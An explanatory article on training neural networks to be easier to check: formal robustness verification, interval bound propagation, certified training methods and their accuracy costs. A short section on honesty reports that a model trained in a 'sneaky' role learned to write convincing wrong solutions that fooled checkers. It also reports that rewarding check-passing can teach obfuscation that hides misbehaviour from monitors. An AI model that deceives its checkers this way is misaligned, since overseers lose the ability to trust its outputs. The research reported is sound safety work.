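# Training neural networks to be easier to check, and what it costs in capability and honesty

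## What it means to train a network to be checkable

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the function gives good answers on examples. Checking usually happens after training, when someone tries to establish that the finished network has a particular property, such as that its reading of a road sign does not change when a few pixels do. This is slow and often fails with ordinary networks, so some researchers try to train networks that are easy to check and still do their task well. The checker may be a program that constructs mathematical proofs, a researcher who studies the network's internals, or a person or weaker model that reads what the network writes.

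### Networks, losses and perturbations

Proof tools work best on networks built as stacks of layers. Each layer multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants (the biases) and passes every result through an activation function. In a ReLU network, that function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" when z is negative.

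Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives two tiny examples that already show the difficulty. Both have two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The first has only the weights 1, 0 and −1, and computes

max(x₁ − x₂, 0) + max(x₂, 0) − max(−x₂, 0).

The last two terms add up to x₂, so the output is exactly the larger of the two inputs. The second network has the same shape but weights such as 0.33, 1.13 and 0.97. It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It seems to approximate the maximum, but its weights do not show at a glance how good the approximation is or where it fails. Trained networks resemble the second example but have thousands or billions of weights.

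A training loss measures how wrong a network's outputs are, and training repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. This works when the loss varies smoothly with the weights, but not when a language model writes out a solution word by word, because each word is a discrete choice. In that case, developers can use reinforcement learning, where the model produces whole outputs, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training then makes high-reward outputs more likely.

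An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes the network to make a mistake. Researchers define "small" by choosing a number ε and allowing any input x′ in the ε-ball around the original input x, the set of all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε. This norm measures the largest change in any one coordinate, so the ball is a box in which each pixel of an image can change by up to ε independently of the others. In MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, an image has 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, so ε = 0.1 lets each pixel change by up to a tenth of the full range. Such a box contains far too many images to test one by one.

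### The three parts of a check

A check consists of a checker, a property and a checked region. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) expresses the region as a precondition and the property as a postcondition. For every input that satisfies the precondition, the output must satisfy the postcondition. For example, the precondition might admit every image whose pixels are all within 0.1 of those of an image c, and the postcondition might require the same label that c receives. A counterexample is an input inside the region whose output violates the property.

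*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified properties of 45 prototype networks, each with 300 ReLUs, for a collision-avoidance system in unmanned aircraft. One property, which Albarghouthi restates, covers situations where the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away while the system's own aircraft is fast. In these situations, the network's score for doing nothing must stay below 1,500 (the system chooses the action with the lowest score). A proof of this property does not cover what the network does when the intruder is close.

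Formal checks cover only modest properties because nobody can define mathematically what it means for a picture to show a cat. Bollig remarks that anyone who could would probably not need the network. People therefore check properties they can state, mainly robustness, which means that the label stays the same throughout the ε-ball around an input.

The scheme also fits checkers that don't produce proofs. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a small language model or a person short of time checks a worked solution to a grade-school maths problem. The property is that the final answer is right, and the checked region is all problems of that kind.

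### Soundness, completeness and the difficulty of exact answers

In the standard terms, used in *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025), a checker is sound if everything it accepts is true, and complete if it accepts everything that is true. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A search for adversarial perturbations is also a complete checker if it accepts whenever it finds no counterexample, because it will never find one where none exists. It is not sound, because it can miss a counterexample that does exist.

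In the 2025 edition of the annual competition for verification tools, a tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong result (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

For written solutions, the definitions of "complete" and "sound" involve a writer as well as a checker. Kirchner and colleagues call the pair complete if the helpful writer always produces correct solutions and the checker accepts them. The pair is sound if the checker rejects every incorrect solution that any model in the writer's family could produce. Neither people nor language models reach that standard, so in practice the researchers settle for a high acceptance rate on good solutions and a low one on bad solutions from a limited set of attacks. This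 soundness is much weaker than a proof tool's, which limits how far one can trust the results.

Even a verifier's proof holds only for the version of the network it analyses. Szász and colleagues point out that verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, while computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. For example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 or 1. The researchers built networks that exploit such differences, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the running network's output.

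Exact verification is sound and complete, but slow. Once the on-off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network is linear, and linear programming, a standard method, solves the problem quickly. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns, which is about 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of an aircraft network. Good tools skip most of these patterns, but a single instance can still take several days, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

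Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. This means that a "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can confirm quickly, and that a fast method for every instance would also give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems. Their proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021). The original proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate without showing that its real-valued coordinates have a short description, so Sälzer and Lange used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs instead. The original translation from 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks whether some true-or-false assignment satisfies a list of three-part clauses, also relied on a component that was meant to force inputs close to 0 or 1 but did not. After repairing the proof, they showed that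 the problem remains hard for networks with one layer and one output. As a corollary, it takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed bound.

Exact verification of ReLU networks can be hard even when their weights are not exactly aligned. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no exact verifier can be fast on average for every starting network, even after random noise of a fixed size is added to every weight and bias. The theorem concerns the worst starting networks, and Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard to verify. Training could therefore still produce networks that are easier to verify.

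The alternative is to give up completeness. A relaxed method replaces the exact set of possible outputs with a larger, simpler set that certainly contains it. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the choice as one between exponential worst-case search and a polynomial relaxation without the completeness guarantee. A toy network in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the loss of precision. Its input x lies between 0 and 1, its two hidden units compute x + 2 and −x + 2, and its output is their sum, which is always 4. Interval bounds, the crudest relaxation, are computed for each unit separately, so they show only that the output lies between 3 and 5. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove that the output exceeds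 3.5.

### What training adds

Most methods have the same skeleton. The developer minimises

task loss + λ · (a measure of how hard the network is to check),

where λ sets how much the second term counts. In the certified training that Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) study in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, an early version of the loss is κ · (loss on clean inputs) + (1 − κ) · (verified loss). The verified loss is an upper limit, from a relaxed verifier, on how badly the network could do anywhere in the ε-ball. A more recent example, *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026), penalises the width of the computed output set, with a weight β. From β = 0.05 upwards the computed set already matched the outputs found by sampling on both benchmarks. More weight could then shrink the set only by making the function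 itself vary less, and accuracy fell. Past some point the extra term no longer buys easier checking, only a blander network.

Training can impose a constraint instead of adding a term to the loss. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Gao and colleagues obtained weight sparsity, meaning that most weights are exactly zero. They kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In reinforcement learning, the addition goes into the reward. Kirchner and colleagues reward a helpful solution for being correct and also for convincing the checker. Other researchers change the network's building blocks. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classifies networks made entirely of logic gates as "verifiability by design" because existing logic solvers can verify them more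 efficiently.

These methods act on different things. Certified training, output-width penalties and training for stable ReLUs all shape the bounds that a proof tool can compute. A stable ReLU stays on or stays off across the whole ε-ball. Weight sparsity shapes the network's internal structure, mainly to help researchers find the circuit, the small part of a network that suffices for one behaviour. A reward for convincing solutions shapes only the text the model writes and does not constrain its internal computation. The same is true of efforts to keep a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, useful to a monitor.

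### Checkable, correct, robust, explainable

Checkability is how reliably, and with how little effort, a given checker can establish a given property. It differs from the property itself, because a network can have a property that the checker cannot prove. Xiao and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier to resist attacks, and it appeared accurate and robust, labelling 99.17% of unmodified test images correctly and about 95% under a strong attack. But their exact verifier, given an hour per image, proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 images, found counterexamples for 4, and reached no verdict on the other 77.

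Written answers can also be correct but hard to check. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model for correct answers alone, it solved maths problems well, but people with limited time found its solutions difficult to evaluate. A solution that reads clearly can still be wrong. Kirchner and colleagues also trained the model in a second, "sneaky" role to write convincing solutions with wrong answers, and human judges caught fewer of them over successive rounds.

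Explainability also differs from legibility, which Kirchner and colleagues use to mean that a reader can tell whether a solution is correct, however the model produced it. An explanation describes how the model reached its answer, whether or not the answer is right. For example, a faithful record of an addition that contains a mistake explains the wrong total without correcting it.

Checkability also depends on the checking method and the property being checked. Xiao and colleagues report that when Raghunathan and colleagues applied their own relaxed proof method to a network that others had trained for a different method, they could prove robustness on less than 10% of inputs.

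### Three costs, and why anyone pays them

A network trained to satisfy a checker may lose capability, or need more computation to avoid losing it. Because λ and similar settings let developers trade one goal for the other, a single pair of scores isn't enough to judge a method. Suppose one network scores 80% on clean accuracy and 60% on certified accuracy, the share of test inputs with a proof of robustness, and another scores 70% and 65%. Neither is better on both measures, but both are better than a third network that scores 69% and 59%. The results that no other result beats on both measures form the Pareto front, and a fair comparison of methods compares their fronts. When Kaulen and colleagues did this for certified training, they found settings for most methods that beat the published results on both measures, which suggests that part of the reported loss in accuracy came from poor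 tuning. Fronts can also improve as models grow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), larger models with the same number of nonzero weights were both more capable and easier to interpret.

Training a network to be checkable may also worsen its behaviour outside the checked region. A proof for ε = 0.1, for example, does not cover a rotated digit. Training encourages tight bounds only inside the checked region, so a network with limited capacity could in principle behave worse elsewhere as a result, though whether this happens is an empirical question.

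The third is honesty, where the kind of checker matters most. Before training, passing a check is evidence that the network has the property. Once passing the check earns reward, a network can score well by having the property or merely by appearing to have it. A sound proof tool rules out mere appearance for the exact property it proves, but a human reader or a model does not. The sneaky solutions show how convincing a network can learn to be without being correct. The misbehaviour may then continue while the signs of it disappear, which researchers call obfuscation.

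People accept these risks because they often can't get an answer otherwise. Xiao and colleagues argued in 2018 that the usual separation of training from verification, though natural, misses a chance to align the two. They proposed designing them together, which they called co-design. On the MNIST classifier above, they added a penalty on large weights and deleted the smallest ones. Test accuracy fell from 99.17% to 98.99%. The verifier proved robustness for 89.13% of the full test set with two minutes per image, whereas the earlier test had used 100 images and allowed an hour for each. MNIST is about the easiest image task, so the loss of accuracy there is probably close to the minimum. For language models, the motive is more about the future. Kirchner and colleagues expect that if models come to write solutions people can no longer evaluate unaided, training for legibility will help people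 judge whether those solutions are correct.

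## Training on a provable bound

Certified training puts a relaxed verifier inside the training loop and adjusts the weights to lower the verified loss, which is the verifier's upper bound on the network's loss anywhere in the ε-ball. Most methods compute this bound with interval bound propagation (IBP), the crude relaxation that could only place an output of exactly 4 somewhere between 3 and 5. Training with tighter relaxations usually doesn't produce better networks, and the reasons help explain why certified training reduces accuracy.

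### Passing a box through the network

IBP describes the box of allowed inputs by a centre c and a radius r for each coordinate. At the start, c is the image and every entry of r is ε. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, set out how each layer changes the box. A linear layer with weights W and biases b gives

c′ = W·c + b and r′ = |W|·r,

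where |W| is W with its minus signs removed. The signs don't matter for the radius because a weight of −3 moves the output exactly as far as a weight of 3, and IBP assumes that all the inputs push the output the same way at once. A ReLU needs the two ends of each interval:

l = max(c − r, 0) and u = max(c + r, 0).

The new centre is (u + l)/2 and the new radius is (u − l)/2. Repeating this up to the last layer gives a lower and an upper limit for every output, and takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice.

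Suppose a network has one input x between 0.9 and 1.1, so c = 1 and r = 0.1. Two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both compute ReLU(x), and the output is h₁ − h₂, which is 0 for every x. After the first layer, both units have centre 1 and radius 0.1, and the ReLUs change nothing because the whole interval is positive. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the new centre is 1 − 1 = 0, but the new radius is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. IBP therefore gives the range [−0.2, 0.2]. Each endpoint combines a value of 1.1 for one hidden unit with 0.9 for the other, although no single x produces both.

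If both output weights are 0, the network still outputs 0 for every x, and the IBP radius is exactly 0. Less trivial functions can also get different bounds from different weights. For positive x, the outputs 2h₁ − h₂ and h₁ both equal x, but IBP gives [0.7, 1.3] for the first and the exact range, [0.9, 1.1], for the second. Training on interval bounds therefore favours some weights over others that compute the same function.

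### The verified loss

A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest logit. For an image whose correct class is y, let the margin mᵢ be the logit of y minus the logit of a wrong class i. The prediction is correct if every margin is positive. A relaxed verifier computes a lower bound lᵢ on each margin that holds throughout the ε-ball, so if every lᵢ is positive, the network is provably robust on that image.

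The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, can be written as

ln(1 + Σᵢ exp(−mᵢ)),

which grows as any margin shrinks. Replacing each mᵢ with lᵢ gives the verified loss. No allowed perturbation can cause a higher loss than this, because none can push a margin below its lower bound.

Suppose there are two classes and the margin is 2h₁ − h₂ from the example above. The worst input is x = 0.9, where the loss is 0.341. IBP only guarantees a margin of 0.7, which gives a verified loss of 0.403. Rewriting the margin as h₁ lowers the verified loss to 0.341 without changing the network's answers. So the verified loss can fall because the network has become more robust, or because its weights have become easier to bound.

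### Four ways to use the bound

Adversarial training estimates the worst case from below. It runs an attack, usually projected gradient descent (PGD), which moves the input in small steps that raise the loss while keeping it inside the ε-ball. The network then trains on the loss at the point where the attack ends, which gives

adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss.

Proof tools can prove almost nothing about networks trained on PGD attacks, such as the MNIST classifier of Xiao and colleagues. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) used PGD attacks to train CNN7, the field's standard seven-layer convolutional network. Their verifier had 1,000 seconds for each of the first ten test images and could not certify any of them.

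Plain IBP training, which Gowal and colleagues introduced, uses the mixture of clean and verified loss weighted by κ. The developer lowers κ from 1 to 0 while raising ε from 0 to its final value, because training becomes unstable if it starts with the full box. In early versions this ramp-up took hundreds of passes through the training data. Shi and colleagues later shortened it with different starting weights, an extra penalty and normalisation layers.

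CROWN-IBP, from Zhang and colleagues, uses IBP for the intermediate layers and a linear relaxation called CROWN to get a tighter bound on the output. CROWN encloses each ReLU between two straight lines and substitutes these backwards, layer by layer, until the output bound depends only on the input. In the worked example, CROWN would substitute x for both hidden units before subtracting, and get exactly 0. During ramp-up, a second setting, β, moves the loss from CROWN-IBP bounds back to plain IBP bounds.

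SABR, from Müller and colleagues, keeps the IBP loss but applies it to a smaller box. PGD first finds a point where the loss is high, and IBP then bounds a box of radius τ·ε around it, where τ lies between 0 and 1. A τ of 1 gives IBP training on the whole region, and a τ of 0 gives adversarial training. MTL-IBP, from De Palma and colleagues, makes the mixture explicit:

α · (verified loss) + (1 − α) · (adversarial loss).

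SABR and most MTL-IBP losses are no longer upper bounds on the worst-case loss. This doesn't make the resulting certificates unsound, because a separate verifier checks the trained network over the full ε-ball, and its proofs don't depend on how the network was trained. A poorly chosen training loss can still make the network hard to certify.

### Why looser bounds train better networks

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations at ε = 0.3, using each relaxation for both training and certification. To measure tightness, they applied all five to an ordinary network and calculated how many images each could certify across a range of ε. CROWN was tighter than IBP, scoring 3.36 against 0.73. But the network trained with IBP reached a certified accuracy of 86.8%, compared with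 70.2% for the one trained with CROWN.

The pattern largely held on FashionMNIST (clothing images), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). On CIFAR-10, IBP reached 29.0%, compared with 24.3% for the best of the tighter relaxations. The one exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, where a relaxation that uses CROWN only for the final bound beat IBP by 0.7 percentage points.

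Jovanović and colleagues prove that if one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best weights for the tighter one certify at least as many images as the best weights for the looser one. But those weights can be hard to find, because gradient training needs a loss that changes smoothly, and some tight relaxations produce a loss with sudden jumps.

Their example has an input x between −1 and 1, a trainable weight w, and an output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the output's true minimum is 1. CROWN's lower bound equals this minimum when w is at most 0. Once w exceeds 0, CROWN chooses a different lower line for the ReLU, and the bound drops from 1 to about 0. A gradient computed just before w reaches 0 does not reflect this drop.

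Other relaxations avoid the jumps but have a very uneven loss, which Jovanović and colleagues call sensitivity. They shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ and examine how complicated the final bound is as a function of δ. For IBP, the bound is piecewise linear at any depth. For CROWN and DeepZ, another tight relaxation, it can become a ratio of polynomials whose degree is multiplied by up to three times the layer width at each further layer. For a network with five linear layers of 100 units, their formula gives an upper limit of 5.4 billion on the degree. Such functions tend to have many local optima in which training can get stuck.

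By itself, this explanation could be post hoc, since the relaxations differ in many ways. A more controlled test used deliberately worsened versions of IBP. Widening every interval by 1 at both ends before each ReLU lowered certified accuracy on MNIST to 80.0%, and widening by 5 lowered it to 13.4%, so looseness alone is no advantage. The researchers also built versions that were strictly tighter than these but had jumps. The tighter version did slightly better than the smooth one when it had few jumps, at 81.8%, but much worse when it had many, at 57.0% on average. This is fairly good evidence that the harm from jumps can outweigh the benefit of tightness.

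Jovanović and colleagues tried many modifications to the tight relaxations, but removing one defect usually introduced another, and none of the modified relaxations beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) instead smooths the loss so that gradient methods can optimize it. A year later, in *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues still judged IBP's interval box the most effective approximation for training.

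### What interval training does to the weights

IBP's bounds can certify a network despite starting loose because they tighten during training. Mao and colleagues measured this in 2023 with a quantity they call propagation tightness, which is the radius of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the radius of the box that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP's box is as small as possible.

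For a network of two linear layers without ReLUs, the smallest box has radius |W₂W₁|·ε and the IBP box has radius |W₂|·|W₁|·ε. The first takes absolute values after multiplying the matrices, and the second takes them before. In the example above, 2h₁ − h₂ has a tightness of 0.1/0.3, or one third, while h₁ has a tightness of 1. Tightness is 1 exactly when all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign, so that nothing cancels.

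This condition is severe because, when the two layers together form a d × d matrix, at most 2d − 1 of its d² signs can be chosen freely. For a 10 × 10 matrix, that is 19 of the 100 signs.

Networks with random weights are far from meeting this condition. With a hidden layer of 500 units, the expected tightness of two linear layers is about 0.056, so the IBP intervals are roughly eighteen times wider than necessary. Tightness falls exponentially as layers are added. With IBP training on CIFAR-10, tightness rose with the training ε until it reached 0.98, while PGD training barely changed it, so IBP is nearly exact for networks trained with it even though it verifies ordinary networks poorly.

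The drawback is that the network can no longer use weights whose effects cancel. Mao and colleagues call this over-regularisation, where regularisation means anything that restricts which functions a network can easily learn. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a four-layer network had a tightness of 0.001 and a clean accuracy of 81.2% when trained with PGD, 0.182 and 75.6% with SABR, and 0.803 and 63.0% with IBP.

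Greater tightness did not lead to more certified images. IBP certified 51.3% of the images and SABR 57.7%. IBP-R, an older method that uses interval bounds only as a mild penalty, had a tightness of just 0.033 and certified 62.0%, although the 62.0% comes from its original publication and not from the same experiment.

These methods differ in more than tightness, so comparing them can't show that tightness causes the loss. SABR allows a more controlled test, because researchers can change the size of its box without changing the rest of the method. As they shrank the box from the full ε-ball, tightness fell sharply, while clean accuracy and certified accuracy both rose. Certified accuracy stopped improving at about 40% of the full radius.

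For larger perturbations the restriction is harder to avoid. In the four-layer network at ε = 8/255, IBP and SABR had tightness above 0.9 and certified about 31% of images, while IBP-R certified 27.9%. *CTBENCH* (Mao and colleagues) found the same difference between small and large perturbations in a wider comparison. At small ε, the methods with the lowest tightness consistently had the highest certified accuracy. At large ε the relationship was much less clear, and all the networks were considerably tighter. *CTBENCH* concludes that developers have to loosen the restriction cleverly, and that doing it badly at large ε certifies fewer images.

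Accuracy also depends on the network's architecture. In the 2023 experiments with IBP on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, but it kept rising as the layers became wider. Doubling the width of CNN7 raised IBP-R's clean accuracy from 78.4% to 80.5% and its certified accuracy from 60.9% to 62.0%. A wider network can therefore offset part of the penalty, though the gains are modest.

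### How much accuracy the guarantee costs

Kaulen and colleagues compared the methods' Pareto fronts by training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255 and 8/255, and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of slightly larger images, with ε = 1/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so an ε of 2/255 allows each colour value to change by up to 2.

An automatic search adjusted all the settings together, including the learning rate, the length of the ramp-up, the strength of the attack and the balance between the losses. It ran 100 trials from each of three random starts, or 300 trials per benchmark. Running a complete verifier on every trial would have taken too much computation, so a quick, incomplete verifier guided the search. The researchers then tested representative networks from the resulting front with the verifier α,β-CROWN, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image.

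The table compares the results with earlier ones and with the same architecture trained without certification. Each entry gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Kaulen and colleagues picked two networks per method from their fronts to compare with the two earlier results.

| Benchmark | Training | Earlier paper | Mao and colleagues, CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues, network A | Network B |
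|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Ordinary | – | 91.27 / – | – | – |
| | PGD | – | 88.67 / ≈0 | – | – |
| | IBP | 66.84 / 52.85 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 71.40 / 55.54 | 69.18 / 55.99 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 71.52 / 53.97 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.78 / 59.86 | 76.33 / 60.94 |
| | SABR | 79.24 / 62.84 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 81.96 / 64.11 | 80.15 / 64.44 |
| | MTL-IBP | 80.11 / 63.24 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.95 / 63.99 | 79.87 / 64.54 |
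| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | – | 91.27 / – | – | – |
| | PGD | – | 78.71 / ≈0 | – | – |
| | IBP | 48.94 / 34.97 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 52.59 / 35.09 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 46.29 / 33.38 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 55.11 / 33.77 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| | SABR | 52.38 / 35.13 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 56.06 / 34.26 |
| | MTL-IBP | 53.35 / 35.44 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 55.29 / 34.49 | 54.18 / 35.27 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Ordinary | – | 47.96 / – | – | – |
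| | PGD | – | 46.78 / ≈0 | – | – |
| | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

Even the certified networks with the highest clean accuracy in the table have lower clean accuracy than ordinarily trained networks, by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 35 points at 8/255 and 6 points on Tiny ImageNet. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the gap is less than 1 point. Kaulen and colleagues' SABR network reached 98.77% clean and 93.43% certified accuracy, while ordinary training reached 99.50% clean accuracy.

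Based on the PGD rows, training against attacks accounts for about 13 of the 35 points lost at 8/255, and making robustness provable accounts for the other 22 or so. That further loss doesn't improve resistance to known attacks. In the CTBENCH tests, the PGD network withstood attacks on 35.9% of the images and the MTL-IBP network on 36.0%. A stronger form of adversarial training reached 42.5%, with a clean accuracy of 79.0%. Unlike the adversarially trained networks, the MTL-IBP network came with proofs of robustness for nearly all the images on which it withstood attack.

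Some of the apparent progress in this field came from poor tuning of older methods. When Kaulen and colleagues retuned CROWN-IBP, it gained almost 9 points of clean accuracy and almost 4 of certified accuracy over its CTBENCH result at 2/255. They found that shifting gradually from clean to verified loss, a step later work had dropped, was crucial for both IBP and CROWN-IBP. The gains don't seem to come from their software, since earlier researchers' settings gave results similar to the published ones when rerun in it. After tuning, SABR and MTL-IBP still led clearly at the small radii, with SABR tending to be better for clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for certified accuracy.

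Progress has largely stalled at 8/255. IBP, the oldest of the four methods, has the highest certified accuracy among the tuned networks in the table (35.35%), and all four methods contribute to the combined Pareto front. The same seems to be true of MNIST at ε = 0.3.

Different methods also fail on some of the same images. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues compared six certified networks on MNIST at ε = 0.3 and found that all six failed to certify the same 452 of the 10,000 test images. If the failures were independent, we would expect about zero such images. Those images may be hard for any method, or the six methods may share a limitation, since they all rely on intervals.

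Some evidence suggests a shared limitation. SortNet, which uses a different kind of unit that strictly limits how fast its output can change, reached 54.84% clean and 40.39% certified accuracy at 8/255. Its certified accuracy is about 5 points higher than that of any ReLU network in the table. But it does much worse on Tiny ImageNet, with 25.69% clean and 18.18% certified accuracy.

All the certified results in the table are probably somewhat too high, because Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by looking at test-set results, as is common in this field, to keep their figures comparable. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning, the new fronts were worse throughout for every method at 2/255 and almost everywhere at 8/255. Some of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. Still, the clean accuracies above are best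 treated as optimistic, which would make the true penalty larger.

Some networks could also be on the front by chance, because the search trained each one only once. Repeated training with three random seeds gave standard deviations of up to 0.5 points, and the researchers treat smaller differences as insignificant. Many of the claimed advances at 8/255 are smaller than 0.5 points.

### Learning from a network that nobody can certify

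Adversarially trained networks have much higher clean accuracy than certified ones, so two methods from 2026 use them as teachers. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to match a teacher's outputs or internal activations as well as to predict the correct labels. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, in which the student matches the teacher's activations just before the last layer and also trains on a mixture of adversarial and interval bounds. On CIFAR-10, CC-Dist reached 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 55.13% clean and 35.52% certified accuracy at 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, it reached 43.78% clean and 27.88% certified accuracy.

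Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their AD-CERT loss is

(1 − α) · KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv) + α · (verified loss),

where x_adv is the image after an attack on the student and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The student should respond to the attacked image as the teacher responds to the clean one. This also gives training a place to stop. If the teacher assigns 90% to "cat" and 10% to "dog", the best logit margin for the student is ln 9, or about 2.2. With an ordinary label, a larger margin always lowers the loss, so the training keeps pushing the logits apart.

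AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255, and 40.06% and 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet. The students' clean accuracy was 9.46 points below their teachers' at 2/255 and 19.86 points below at 8/255, but the verifier could certify practically nothing about any of the teachers.

Melis and colleagues describe these certified accuracies as the best so far for ReLU networks, but they compare them mainly with the CTBENCH figures. On Tiny ImageNet, the tuned SABR network in the table reaches 40.61% and 28.86%, beating AD-CERT on both measures without a teacher. AD-CERT compares better on CIFAR-10, where no tuned network in the table beats it on both measures at either radius.

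Their direct comparison with CC-Dist needs similar caution. With the same teacher and settings for both methods, AD-CERT certified 5.40 points more at 2/255. But those settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and CC-Dist scored only 59.80% with them, compared with 64.60% in De Palma's own experiments. The two methods are probably at different points on much the same trade-off, with CC-Dist better on clean images and AD-CERT slightly better on certificates.

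Even with distillation, researchers have to choose how much weight to give the verified loss. When Melis and colleagues reduced this weight, α, accuracy on clean and attacked images rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but then collapsed.

### The proof still takes time

Certified training makes proofs feasible, but they can still take a lot of computation. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,311 hours to verify the selected MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 hours to verify the SABR networks. Cutting the time limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced these totals to 208 and 227 hours and left the Pareto fronts unchanged. They suggest that researchers aim for networks that are quick to verify, rather than use longer time limits to certify a few more images.

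Verifiers still fail to settle some images for networks trained this way. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included a benchmark of 60 robustness questions about six networks trained with MTL-IBP. The benchmark's organisers chose 18 of the questions because α,β-CROWN, which went on to win the competition, had failed to settle them in 1,000 seconds. Much of the remaining work comes from unstable ReLUs, which can switch on or off within the ε-ball. Certified training reduces their number as a side effect, but developers can also train networks specifically to have fewer of them.

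## Keeping ReLUs stable so that proofs run faster

Xiao and colleagues trained networks to have fewer unstable ReLUs, because these units are the main reason exact verification is slow. They wanted to shorten the proof no matter which exact verifier produced it.

### Why verifiers branch

A verifier starts by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each ReLU's input that hold across the whole ε-ball. If l is at least 0 or u is at most 0, the ReLU is stable, and the verifier can replace it with a linear function. If l is negative and u is positive, the verifier may have to consider the "on" and "off" cases separately.

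Most current tools organise these cases with branch-and-bound. As *Learning to Split* (2025) explains, the search forms a tree with the original problem at its root, and each split creates two smaller problems, one with a chosen ReLU on and one with it off. The verifier recomputes the bounds in each and closes the branch if they prove the property. It stops when it finds a counterexample or has closed every branch.

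Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, the output is ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that the output is at most 1. Both ReLUs are unstable, and interval bounds only show that the output is at most 2. If the verifier assumes that x is at least 0, the first ReLU outputs x and the second outputs 0, so the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is also at most 1. Splitting one ReLU also stabilises the other, so the proof needs only one split.

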